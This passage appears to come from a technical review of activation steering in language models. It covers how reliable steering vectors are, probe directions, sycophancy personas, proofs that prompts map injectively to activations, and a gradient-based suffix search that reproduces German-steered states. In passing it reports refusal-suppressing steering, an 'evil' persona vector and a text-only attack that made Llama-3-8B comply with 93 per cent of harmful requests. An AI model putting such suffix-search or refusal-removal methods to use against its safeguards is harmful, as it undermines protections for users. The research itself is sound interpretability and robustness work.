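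The classifier was worst at separating successful steering from under-steering, the distinction most needed to judge a near match. It caught 87 to 93 per cent of the over-steered replies but labelled 20 to 37 per cent of the successful ones as under-steered. States just below and just above the threshold for a behaviour are hard to tell apart, even using activations from many layers and several tokens. A text input that comes close to the German-steered state may well fall in this range. The classifier couldn't be applied directly to such an input, because it compares steered and unsteered runs of the same tokens.

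### Which behaviours steer reliably

Some behaviours respond to steering far more reliably than others, and the activations used to build the steering vector give an early indication of which ones. In a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun built a steering vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions, measuring how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't.

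On average, steering shifted answers as intended, but the answers to 29 to 43 per cent of questions shifted the opposite way, depending on the format of the training prompts. Across individual sets of questions, this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. So steering activations at one layer can't be relied on even to push an answer in the intended direction.

Two properties of the training activations predicted steering success. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector $\Delta_i$, and the steering vector $s$ is the mean of these. The first property was how closely the $\Delta_i$ agreed with $s$, which Braun measured as the mean cosine between them. Adding $s$ moves most activations in a suitable direction when the pairs agree, but if they disagree, their differences largely cancel and no single vector suits them all.

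The cancellation also shows up in the lengths of the vectors. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{mean length of the } \Delta_i}{\text{length of } s}$$

equals 1 if all the differences are identical, and grows as they diverge. It was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences within a set have about equal lengths, these ratios correspond to an average cosine between pairs of roughly 0.25 and 0.06. Even the behaviours that steered best were therefore only loosely described by one direction.

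The other predictor was how well positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector. Braun projected both groups onto it and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_\pm$ are the means of the projections and $\sigma_\pm^2$ their variances. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, $d'$ is 2. Larger values went with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. For a German vector, a low $d'$ would be a warning before any steering that German and English examples overlap along that direction.

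Braun tried seven formats for the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was consistently better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. These results come from one fairly old model and from choices between two set answers, so they may not apply to long free-form replies.

### Directions that separate behaviours without controlling them

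A probe finds a difference in activations that accompanies a behaviour, but several directions can capture that difference equally well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared the difference-of-means vector with a direction fitted by regression, and the two separated the test prompts about equally well. When the study refitted them on the other half of the data, the difference-of-means direction stayed similar (a cosine of 0.82 between the halves), while the regression direction changed greatly (0.29). Predictive accuracy alone therefore does not determine the direction, and directions that predict equally well need not have the same effect when a researcher adds them to the residual stream.

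Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They ran Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations that put pressure on the speaker to agree, each with a neutral persona and with three sycophantic ones: a warm speaker who wants harmony, a charming speaker who flatters to win approval, and an anxious speaker who avoids conflict. They then subtracted the neutral persona's activation from each sycophantic persona's activation to remove what all versions of a situation share.

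They then tested the main directions of these differences in two ways at the last prompt token. In one test, they added the average shift along eight of these directions to a neutral run at layer 18. On average, this recovered 98 per cent of the full behavioural shift for the flattering persona and 86 per cent for the warm one, but only 40 per cent for the anxious one. The warm persona's figure is very uncertain because its standard deviation across situations was 230 percentage points, and the anxious persona's figure had a similar spread.

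Removing the persona directions from a layer had little effect on the next token. Jain and colleagues subtracted the effect of removing random directions, then compared what remained with the effect of wiping out the layer's entire output. It was less than 7 per cent as large, and less than 0.3 per cent at layer 18, where the personas were furthest apart. The effect of removing the directions was largest several layers later, at layer 22 for the warm persona and layer 26 for the anxious one.

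Adding a direction tests whether it can produce an effect, and removing it tests whether the model depends on it. Removing a direction that produces an effect when added can still change little if the model carries the same information in several places. The extent of the removal also matters. Jain and colleagues removed the directions at one layer and one token position, so later layers could restore the information from elsewhere. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed its direction at every layer and reported a much larger effect.

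### Effects through pathways the model leaves idle

A direction can also drive a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't use on its own. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per vector. The first reflects whether the prompt is in German, but nothing later in the model depends on it. A nonzero second number would switch the reply to German, but that number is 0 on every ordinary prompt. An English prompt gives $(0, 0)$ and a German prompt gives $(2, 0)$.

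The projection onto the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ is higher for the German prompt than for the English one, so it identifies the language correctly. If a researcher copies only the component along this diagonal from the German run into the English one, the English activation becomes $(1, 1)$. The second number is now 1, so the reply switches to German. Copying the whole German activation instead gives $(2, 0)$, which has no effect on the reply. The diagonal therefore predicts the language and can change the reply, even though the model never uses this route on ordinary prompts.

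Researchers disagree about how often dormant pathways explain results in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that Makelov and colleagues attributed one published case to such a pathway and that Wu and colleagues dispute this. Tanyel and Ayvaz examine the related puzzle of why a method that learns which part of an activation to copy often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does, even though the whole contains the part.

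Their explanation starts from a sum. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two runs' activations and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each coordinate. For a complete set of perpendicular unit directions $d_k$, the effects of copying the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole:

$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_k (w \cdot d_k)(d_k \cdot \Delta).$$

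With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, -2)$, copying the whole activation changes the score by 1. Copying only the first coordinate changes it by 3, because this leaves out the second coordinate's contribution of −2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest changes the score in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept better.

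Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's activations so that copying along it produces a desired answer. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction found just before the output had three times as much effect on the answer as replacing the entire review. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then trained the direction to reproduce the effect of replacing the text, instead of rewarding an ever larger effect. Across fourteen models, this brought the result at that point close to the effect of the text itself, which showed that most of the excess had come from the training objective.

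Difference-of-means vectors involve no such training, so this problem doesn't affect them directly. But researchers usually choose a layer and strength that produce a strong behaviour, and the strongest settings can push activations well outside their usual range. A large steering effect therefore doesn't show that the model produces the same behaviour through the same internal process when it reads text.

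### Similar directions and similar behaviour

It is tempting to infer from a high cosine between two directions that the model uses them on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that this doesn't follow for the parts learned by sparse autoencoders. Each part has a direction $d_j$ and a strength $h_j(x)$ that varies with the input $x$. The proof compares the cosine of two directions with a measure of how far the parts are active together. Over a large sample of inputs $x$, this measure is

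$$\rho = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}.$$

The cosine can be 1 while $\rho$ is 0, for instance if two parts have the same direction but one is active on German recipes and the other on German tax law. It can also be 0 while $\rho$ is 1, if two parts at right angles always occur together. Both can happen even when the autoencoder reproduces the activations exactly.

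Two identical directions at the same layer and position always give the same projection, because no separate strength is involved. But projections onto perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together across all ordinary prompts, so a researcher who sees only those prompts can't tell from the projections which direction drives the behaviour. A new kind of input may raise one projection and leave the other unchanged.

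Steering vectors built for the same behaviour with Braun's seven prompt formats had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. Their average effects were still similar. They agreed much less on individual questions, where some formats tended to succeed when others failed.

The sycophancy study compares activations with replies directly, with mixed results. From layer 14 onwards, probes perfectly distinguished the three sycophantic personas and the neutral one. A language model that saw only the replies, and chose from these four personas and an anti-sycophantic one, identified the right persona 58 per cent of the time. It identified the anxious persona only 19 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The probes had an advantage because the persona's description was in the prompt. Even so, activations that a probe can separate perfectly may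 lead to replies that are hard to tell apart.

Jain and colleagues also asked which sycophantic persona the neutral one resembled most. When they compared activations at layer 18, the anxious persona was nearest in 85 per cent of cases and the flattering one in 7 per cent. When they compared the texts of the replies, using a model that turns sentences into vectors, the flattering persona was nearest in 54 per cent of cases and the anxious one in 21 per cent.

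The similarities between the sycophantic personas, by contrast, had the same order in both spaces:

| Pair of personas | Cosine of activation shifts | Cosine of reply texts |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and anxious | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Warm and flattering | 0.746 | 0.721 |
| Flattering and anxious | 0.630 | 0.689 |

Three pairs can be ranked in only six ways, so agreement would occur by chance one time in six. The reversal for the neutral persona is also not firm, because it depends on how one compares the replies. On the study's sycophancy scale, on which a language model scored replies from 0 to 1, neutral replies averaged 0.35, anxious ones 0.87, warm ones 0.91 and flattering ones 0.94. By that measure, the anxious persona is the closest to neutral, as it is in the activations. Activations may predict how much a reply defers to the user but not which replies are worded most alike. All of these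 results come from one model.

### Why the correlation may fail for selected inputs

A search for a suffix that brings out German has a different aim from sampling ordinary prompts. It keeps whichever tokens improve the reading, regardless of how they do it. To see why this matters, split a reading $r$ into $u + e$, where $u$ is the part that later layers turn into the behaviour and $e$ is the rest. Suppose that the two vary independently around zero in a bell-shaped distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$. Among inputs with reading $r$, the average useful part is then

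$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of input can matter. If ordinary prompts have $\sigma_u = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, the reading and the useful part have a correlation of 0.89, and 80 per cent of a high reading is useful on average. Selecting the ordinary prompts with the highest readings would then do little harm. Strings of unrelated tokens may have a larger $\sigma_e$. If it is 3 and $\sigma_u$ is still 1, only 10 per cent of a high reading is useful on average, so a reading of 5 would correspond to a useful part of 0.5 instead of 4. A reading can therefore predict the useful part well on ordinary prompts but poorly on the inputs a search produces.

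Ordinary prompts change many activations together. Writing a request in German instead of English affects the vector at the last prompt token, the attention cache at every German word, and the activations in all layers. On such prompts, a single vector can predict the reply partly because it varies with the other activations. A search that starts from an English question and matches only that vector may leave the others unchanged.

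The control with the 1-billion-parameter model points to a similar risk. The probe was accurate partly because vague wording tends to lead to clarifying questions. Appending a meaningless string to a clear request can raise the probe's reading without making the request vague, so the probe could lose that part of its accuracy.

Tanyel and Ayvaz provide the closest experimental parallel, although they selected directions rather than inputs. When they rewarded a larger effect, they got directions that exaggerated it, and changing the objective removed most of the exaggeration. Rewarding a closer activation match could similarly produce texts that exaggerate the match. Finding out would require testing those texts, because a probe's accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether this happens.

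## Whether any text can reproduce a steered state exactly

Almost certainly, no text can put a model into exactly the German-steered state. Mishra and colleagues prove this for ordinary steering vectors, building on an earlier result about unsteered prompts. They leave open whether a text can come close.

### Different prompts give different activations

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Some parts of a transformer are not injective, such as the rescaling step, which ignores a vector's length. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the complete function from a prompt to its last-position vector is injective for almost every setting of the model's weights.

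Their proof takes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and lets the weights $\theta$ vary. Let $h(s;\theta)$ be the vector at the last position, and define

$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The two prompts collide (give the same vector) exactly when $g(\theta) = 0$. A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, which makes $g$ *real-analytic*, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. For example, with one weight, $\theta^2 - \theta$ is zero only at 0 and 1. With two weights, the zeros typically form curves, which have no area. Such a set has *measure zero*, so a weight setting drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in it.

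It is therefore enough to find one weight setting at which $g$ is positive. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off all the layers and giving those tokens different vectors makes $g$ positive. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, an attention head can be set to copy a differing token to the last position. Real models needn't resemble these settings, because they are only used to show that $g$ isn't zero everywhere.

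Training changes the weights, so the proof also has to show that training won't move them to values that produce a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient-descent step can bend and stretch the space of weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The guarantee therefore holds after any finite number of steps, and for all prompts up to a given length at once.

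Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. Collisions also occur naturally in models that mark position only by rotating queries and keys. Without a special starting token, a prompt of one token and a prompt that repeats that token give the same last-position vector, because attention averages identical value vectors and gets the same result whatever the attention weights. The proof sketch avoids this by adding position vectors to the token vectors. Chat templates begin with their own fixed token, which removes the exception for ordinary chat prompts.

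In tests on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions (distances below one millionth) at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

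### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If every prompt produces different activations, the activations identify the prompt. SipIt, an algorithm from the same paper, recovers the text one token at a time. It needs the residual-stream vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at position 2.

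For a 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and in a version of Mistral-7B with that vocabulary, it tried 0.19 per cent of the tokens on average. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens, including some random strings, without an error and in 28 seconds on average.

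SipIt also tolerates small errors in the recorded vectors. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the vectors that two different tokens would produce at a position, given the text before it. SipIt still finds the right token if the error is smaller than $\Delta/2$, because the recorded vector is still closest to the true token's vector.

### Why steered states miss the prompts

Some activation vectors can't be produced by any prompt, which means that the function from prompts to activations is not *surjective*. This is because all possible prompts can in principle be listed one after another, while activation vectors vary continuously. The vectors that text can produce are scattered points that take up no volume in the activation space. Steering could still land on one of these points, so this argument alone doesn't show that text can't reproduce a steered state.

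Suppose that the steered prompt is $\tilde{s}$ and its unsteered vector at the injection layer is $h_i(\tilde{s})$, at position $i$. Another prompt $s'$ matches the steered vector at its own position $k$ if

$$h_k(s') = h_i(\tilde{s}) + v,$$

where $v$ includes the steering strength. For a random $v$, the counting argument is enough. Each candidate text works for only one exact value of $v$, namely $h_k(s') - h_i(\tilde{s})$. A draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting any one value, and a list of such values still has a total probability of zero.

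Difference-of-means vectors aren't random, because they come from the same model's activations. If the positive set contained only "Wie geht es dir?" and the negative set only "How are you?", adding their difference to the English prompt's activation would give exactly the German prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore need a further argument for realistic sets. They treat $v$ as a function of the weights, $v(\theta)$, and apply the real-analytic method to

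$$g(\theta) = \lVert h_k(s';\theta) - h_i(\tilde{s};\theta) - v(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The proof gives a weight setting with $g > 0$ for each pair of prompts, so exact matches can occur only on a set of weights with measure zero. "Almost surely" in this result refers to the weights, so the claim is that only an exceptional model would have such a match.

The proof assumes that the examples vary in length and that, within either set, no token position holds the same token in every example. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical sets. Chat prompts don't strictly satisfy it, because they share template tokens, but the conclusion probably still holds because tokens common to both sets cancel in the subtraction. The assumption is meant to exclude cases like the two-sentence example, where the two sets differ in exactly the same way as the prompts being compared.

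One could also choose the vector to force a match:

$$v^* = h_k(s') - h_i(\tilde{s}).$$

Steering with $v^*$ gives the prompt the same vector at position $i$ as the other text has at position $k$. But if each text gains another token and the steering continues with $v^*$, the vectors at the new tokens almost surely differ, because $v^*$ corrects the difference between the two texts at one position, and that difference changes as the texts continue.

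Steering can imitate text in a more limited way. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, in a single attention head, changing an existing token's vector can have the same effect as adding a prompt token, if some direction alters the existing token's key, and hence its weight, without altering its value. Suppose that, before the head scales its weights to sum to one, the existing token has a weight of 1 and a value of 10, and the added token has a weight of 3 and a value of 2. The existing token alone would contribute the same total, $1 \times 10 + 3 \times 2 = 16$, if its weight and value were both changed to 4.

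Their result applies to one layer, with all the other vectors held fixed, and they don't claim a match across the whole model. A change that works for one query may fail for another, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from a set of suitable queries. They also start with a text and construct a steering change to fit it, so their result doesn't provide a text for a steering vector chosen in advance.

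### The obstacle is the vocabulary

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that a transformer can reach any activation state if the user can choose any input vectors, not only those in the vocabulary, so the layers themselves don't make steered states unreachable.

Their argument uses the rescaling step. Each part of a layer computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN rescales the vector $x$ and $f$ is attention or the MLP. To produce a chosen output $y$, the input must satisfy

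$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Rescaled vectors have limited length, so the length of $f$'s output is at most some number $M$. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required $x$. The argument also works for a whole sequence of vectors, and one can repeat it down through the layers.

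For a 20-token question steered towards German, some sequence of 20 input vectors must therefore produce the steered state exactly, at every position of the injection layer. Those vectors almost certainly won't all belong to real tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't apply directly to attacks that use text.

A *soft suffix*, made of freely chosen vectors, is more limited because the question before it stays fixed. No suffix, whether soft or made of real tokens, can change the activations at the question's positions, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If steering alters the activations there, a suffix can at best match the steered activations from the point where it begins.

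### Trying to invert steered states

Mishra and colleagues tested their result on the 1-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on a Qwen 2.5 chat model about half that size. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations, but when given the steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

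That failure means no text could have matched the steered run from its first position onwards. The vector at position 1 depends on only one token, so trying every token in the vocabulary covers texts of any length. But the search didn't test texts that match only at a later position, such as the last template token. The number of candidates for such a match grows exponentially with length, and SipIt can't narrow them down without a matching beginning.

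The team then took the nearest real token at each position, even though none matched. These tokens usually spelled the original prompt exactly, and otherwise differed from it at only a few positions. The unsteered model always behaved normally when given the reconstructed prompts. So the prompt nearest to a steered state in which the model complies with a harmful request was usually that same request, which the unsteered model refuses.

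Geometry helps to explain this. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the vectors that another token and the original one would produce at some position. After steering by $v$, the original token is still the nearer of the two if

$$\delta \cdot v < \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

This always holds if $v$ is shorter than half of $\delta$, as in SipIt's tolerance for errors. It can also hold for a much longer $v$ that is nearly at right angles to $\delta$. If $\delta$ has length 10, $v$ has length 20 and their cosine is 0.2, the left side is 40 and the right side is 50. The steered state is then 20 away from the original token's vector and 20.5 away from the other token's. Steering can move an activation a long way and still leave it closer to the original token's vector than to another's. Mishra and colleagues found that even strong steering usually led back to the original prompt.

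In the caption to their plot of these distances, they conclude that steered activations "do not correspond to other real prompts". The search supports this for texts that match position by position. For longer texts, or for a match at one late position, the conclusion depends on the theorem.

They also tried several other ways of finding a text:

- GEPA, a method that improves a prompt over repeated rounds, tended to produce prompts that showed the model part of the steered reply and asked for the same again. In the published example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused, and the activations didn't match.
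- Prefix tuning placed between 1 and 15 freely chosen vectors before the prompt. It didn't reproduce the steered replies, and neither did the nearest real tokens. In one example, four such vectors made the model continue with a fragment of code instead of refusing, but the real tokens closest to them brought the refusal back.
- An instruction to copy the steered reply did get Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write it out word for word. The activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.

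These were preliminary experiments on a few prompts. The theorem doesn't cover prefix tuning, and Jiang and Haghtalab's result implies that suitable vectors exist when the user can choose all of them. Prefix tuning failed because of the fixed prompt, the small number of free vectors or the search method, and the experiments can't show which.

### Exact equality on a real computer

The proofs use real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round every number, so exact matches are possible. At 16 bits for each of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B vector, there are $2^{36{,}864}$ possible vectors. The model's vocabulary allows more prompts of 2,052 tokens than that, so at least two of them must produce exactly the same vector at the last position. At 4 bits per number, 513 tokens are enough. This counting argument doesn't guarantee that some prompt produces a particular steered vector,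 and it gives no practical way to find a match.

For short prompts, collisions seem to depend on how coarse the rounding is and what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after reducing the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the activations instead produced no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose activations can still take many values, while rounding the activations merges nearby vectors.

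Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounding. They repeated the inversion test on a 4-bit version of the Llama model, and it also failed on steered states. If only the weights had 4 bits, as is usual for such models, the test didn't examine the kind of rounding most likely to create collisions. The test also used the same search as before, starting from the first token, where there are few candidates and an accidental match is least likely.

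### Behaviour that appears as the match worsens

A longer text might reproduce the steered state even if one of the original length does not. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 worked examples before a request, each showing how the model behaves when steered not to refuse. They then appended the steered model's reply and compared the activations at the request and reply positions with those from the steered run.

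In the Llama model, the activations were closest to the steered state when there were no examples, and adding examples moved them further away. Yet the model refused much less often with 32 or 64 examples, so the steered behaviour became more common as the match got worse. The distance also grew in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only slightly, and their refusal rates followed different patterns.

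The distances alone don't justify Mishra and colleagues' inference that the examples and the steering vector work through different mechanisms. A long run of examples changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusing, for instance by adding new topics and a repeated format. The activations could therefore move towards the steered state along the refusal direction and still end up further from that state overall, as the candidate text did in the earlier worked example. Measuring the projection on the steering vector would help, as would a control with equally long but harmless examples.

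The experiment also uses a loose measure of behaviour, counting a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. In one published sample with 64 examples, the model stopped refusing but described a harmless social media programme instead of doing what was asked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusals can disappear without a close match in activations than that examples reproduce the steered model's full behaviour.

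The copying experiment shows more directly that one text can come from different internal states. In a larger test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. Three models all predicted "dog" as the next word, but the vectors at the last position remained clearly distinct. The smallest distance between any two vectors after the final layer ranged from 3.5 in Mistral-7B to 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

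The reason is that a model chooses words by comparing scores. Leaving aside the final rescaling, it scores each token $u$ by multiplying the top-layer vector $h$ with a fixed vector $w_u$. It begins its reply with "Hier" whenever

$$(w_{\text{Hier}} - w_u) \cdot h > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } u.$$

This condition holds throughout a region of activation space. Any text whose activations fall in that region produces the same first word as the steered model, even if no text can produce the steered vector exactly. Each later word depends on a similar condition with its own region. An unreachable state can therefore be very close to reachable ones that lead to the same reply, and a close match of the kind Akar searched for would be consistent with the theorem.

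In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Mishra and colleagues ask whether text can realise "steered activation states", but in the full paper's abstract they ask about "steered behavior". Their theorem applies only to states. Jiang and Haghtalab make the distinction explicitly, noting that a model may be unable to produce some outputs and still produce every harmful one in response to some input.

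Mishra and colleagues have evidence that text can make a model comply nearly as often as steering does, without involving the steered state. On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied 4 per cent of the time without an attack, 93 per cent with a simple text-only attack and 99 per cent with steering, judged by the same list of refusal phrases. A version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations never complied, with or without the text attack, but steering still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. In that model, steering success was a poor guide to whether this particular text would work, though other texts might have worked.

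## A search for text that comes close: making a model answer in German

Text can make a small language model answer in German even if it only approximates the activations produced by steering the model toward German. Akar tested this on four chat models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. For each English question, Akar searched for a 20-token suffix that brought the model's activations close to those of the steered model. On Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes produced German replies to 26 of 30 questions.

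German is a favourable test because steering works well on output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, difference-of-means vectors scored an average of 84.5 per cent across languages, compared with about 67 per cent for written instructions. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) produced the intended language in up to 90 per cent of cases by steering a single feature learned by a sparse autoencoder. Akar had first tried Turkish but found the models' knowledge of it too limited. The other behaviour in the thesis, complying with harmful requests, was harder to reproduce.

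### How Akar built the target

Akar built a separate German vector $v_\ell$ for each of four layers in every model. In Gemma-2-2B these were layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26. The German and English examples came from Dolly, an instruction dataset from Databricks.

The target covers only the template tokens, which sit between the question and the reply. Akar ran the plain question $x$ through the model, recorded the residual-stream vector $h_p^{(\ell)}(x)$ at each template token $p$, and added the steering vector:

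$$t_{\ell,p} = h_p^{(\ell)}(x) + \alpha\, v_\ell.$$

Gemma-2-2B has five such tokens, so with four layers the target consists of 20 vectors, or 46,080 numbers. The target leaves out the activations at the question's positions, which a suffix couldn't change.

Matching this target is only useful if the target itself makes the model answer in German. To check this, Akar added the vectors directly at the template tokens of all four layers, at a steering strength of 2.0 and with no suffix. Gemma-2-2B then answered 27 of 30 questions in German, a target rate of 90 per cent. Akar treats this as the highest rate a matching suffix can achieve.

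The 90 per cent rate is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit. The model can read the keys and values at the suffix's 20 positions while it writes the reply, so the suffix could make German more likely in ways that the target does not capture. The steering test also changed four layers in one run, so the state at layer 14 included the effects of the addition at layer 10. If Akar computed the target separately for each layer, as the formula implies, the state that gave 90 per cent was not exactly the one used as the search target. The thesis gives a German target rate only for Gemma-2-2B at this strength, so the benchmarks for the other three models are unknown.

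### The matching loss and the token search

The search tries to minimise a *loss*, a single number that measures how far a suffix $s$ is from the target:

$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\Vert\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $x \,\Vert\, s$ is the question followed by the suffix, and $a_{\ell,p}$ is the activation that this text produces at layer $\ell$ and template token $p$. The set $\mathcal{L}$ contains the four layers, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the template tokens. The loss adds up the squared distances and is zero only if every vector matches exactly.

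Because the formula doesn't rescale the vectors, layers with longer vectors count for more. A 10 per cent error adds 100 to the loss for a vector of length 100, but 1,600 for a vector of length 400. Residual-stream vectors in Gemma 2 tend to grow longer in higher layers, so the search can usually lower the loss more by improving the match at layer 22 than at layer 10.

Akar took the search procedure from an existing method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient and changed only the loss. The suffix starts as a row of x's. In each of 250 rounds, the program uses gradients to find token swaps that should reduce the loss, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Gemma's vocabulary allows about $10^{108}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, so the search can easily miss the best one.

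The search never examines the model's reply, and the loss doesn't directly reward German words. The search needs access to the model's internals, but anyone can use the finished suffix by typing it after the question.

### Success rates on 30 questions

Akar searched for a separate suffix for each of 30 English questions from Dolly, none of which had been used to make the steering vectors. A reply counted as a success if a language-detection program identified it as German and it didn't just repeat itself. Short German replies containing English names or titles sometimes failed this test. Unlike *CLaS-Bench*, the test didn't check whether the reply addressed the question, so some successful replies may not answer it.

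For comparison, Akar used the same search procedure on two of the models to make them begin their replies with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). This search maximised the probability of the phrase and did not use activations.

| Model | Suffix that matches activations | Suffix aimed at the German phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
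| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | 25 of 30 (83.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30 of 30 (100%) | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 of 30 (96.7%) | not tested |

On Gemma-2-2B, the matching suffixes succeeded on only one question fewer than steering itself. However, the comparison with the phrase search gives matching an advantage. Akar chose the steering vector's layers and token position after comparing the success rates of several combinations, and chose its strength using the same 30 test questions. The phrase search tried only one phrase, and Akar acknowledges that others might have worked better.

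Akar also compared the squared-distance loss with an earlier method by Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, which aims for a chosen cosine between the activation and the steering direction. This method produced German for 53.3 per cent of the questions when applied to the same template tokens of Gemma-2-2B. The rate was likely not higher partly because many activations form the same angle with the steering direction, including some far from the steered state. The full target used by the squared-distance loss is more specific because it also includes everything the steered model retains from the original question.

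Akar also ran searches that started from the words "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's. The final success rates were the same or slightly lower, between 90 and 100 per cent on three models and 86.7 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. But the thesis doesn't report how often the instruction worked before the search changed it. The results therefore show that matching activations can make a model answer in German, but not that it works better than asking the model to do so.

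### How much 26 out of 30 can show

With only 30 questions, the success rates are uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, because the usual normal approximation can be badly wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B's 30 successes out of 30, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100 per cent. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, the Wilson interval, as given in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), is

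$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. For 26 of 30, the numerator is $0.931 \pm 0.137$ and the denominator is 1.128, so the interval runs from 70 to 95 per cent. The same formula gives 74 to 97 per cent for the target rate, 22 to 54 per cent for the phrase search on Gemma-2-2B, and 89 to 100 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.

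The matching suffixes' advantage over the phrase search on Gemma-2-2B is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The near-tie between suffixes and steering is much less certain, because a true gap of ten percentage points in either direction would also fit these counts. The Qwen3-1.7B comparison is weak too. Even if the matching suffixes succeeded on four questions where the phrase search failed, and never the reverse, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

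These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The search also makes random choices, controlled by a number called a *seed*, and most of Akar's results come from a single seed. In a side experiment at a steering strength of 1.0, storing Gemma-2-2B's weights with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the success rate from 53.3 to 70 per cent, or from 16 questions to 21. Akar considers this gap within the variation between seeds. If so, a difference of five questions between two single-seed runs is weak evidence that one setup works better than the other.

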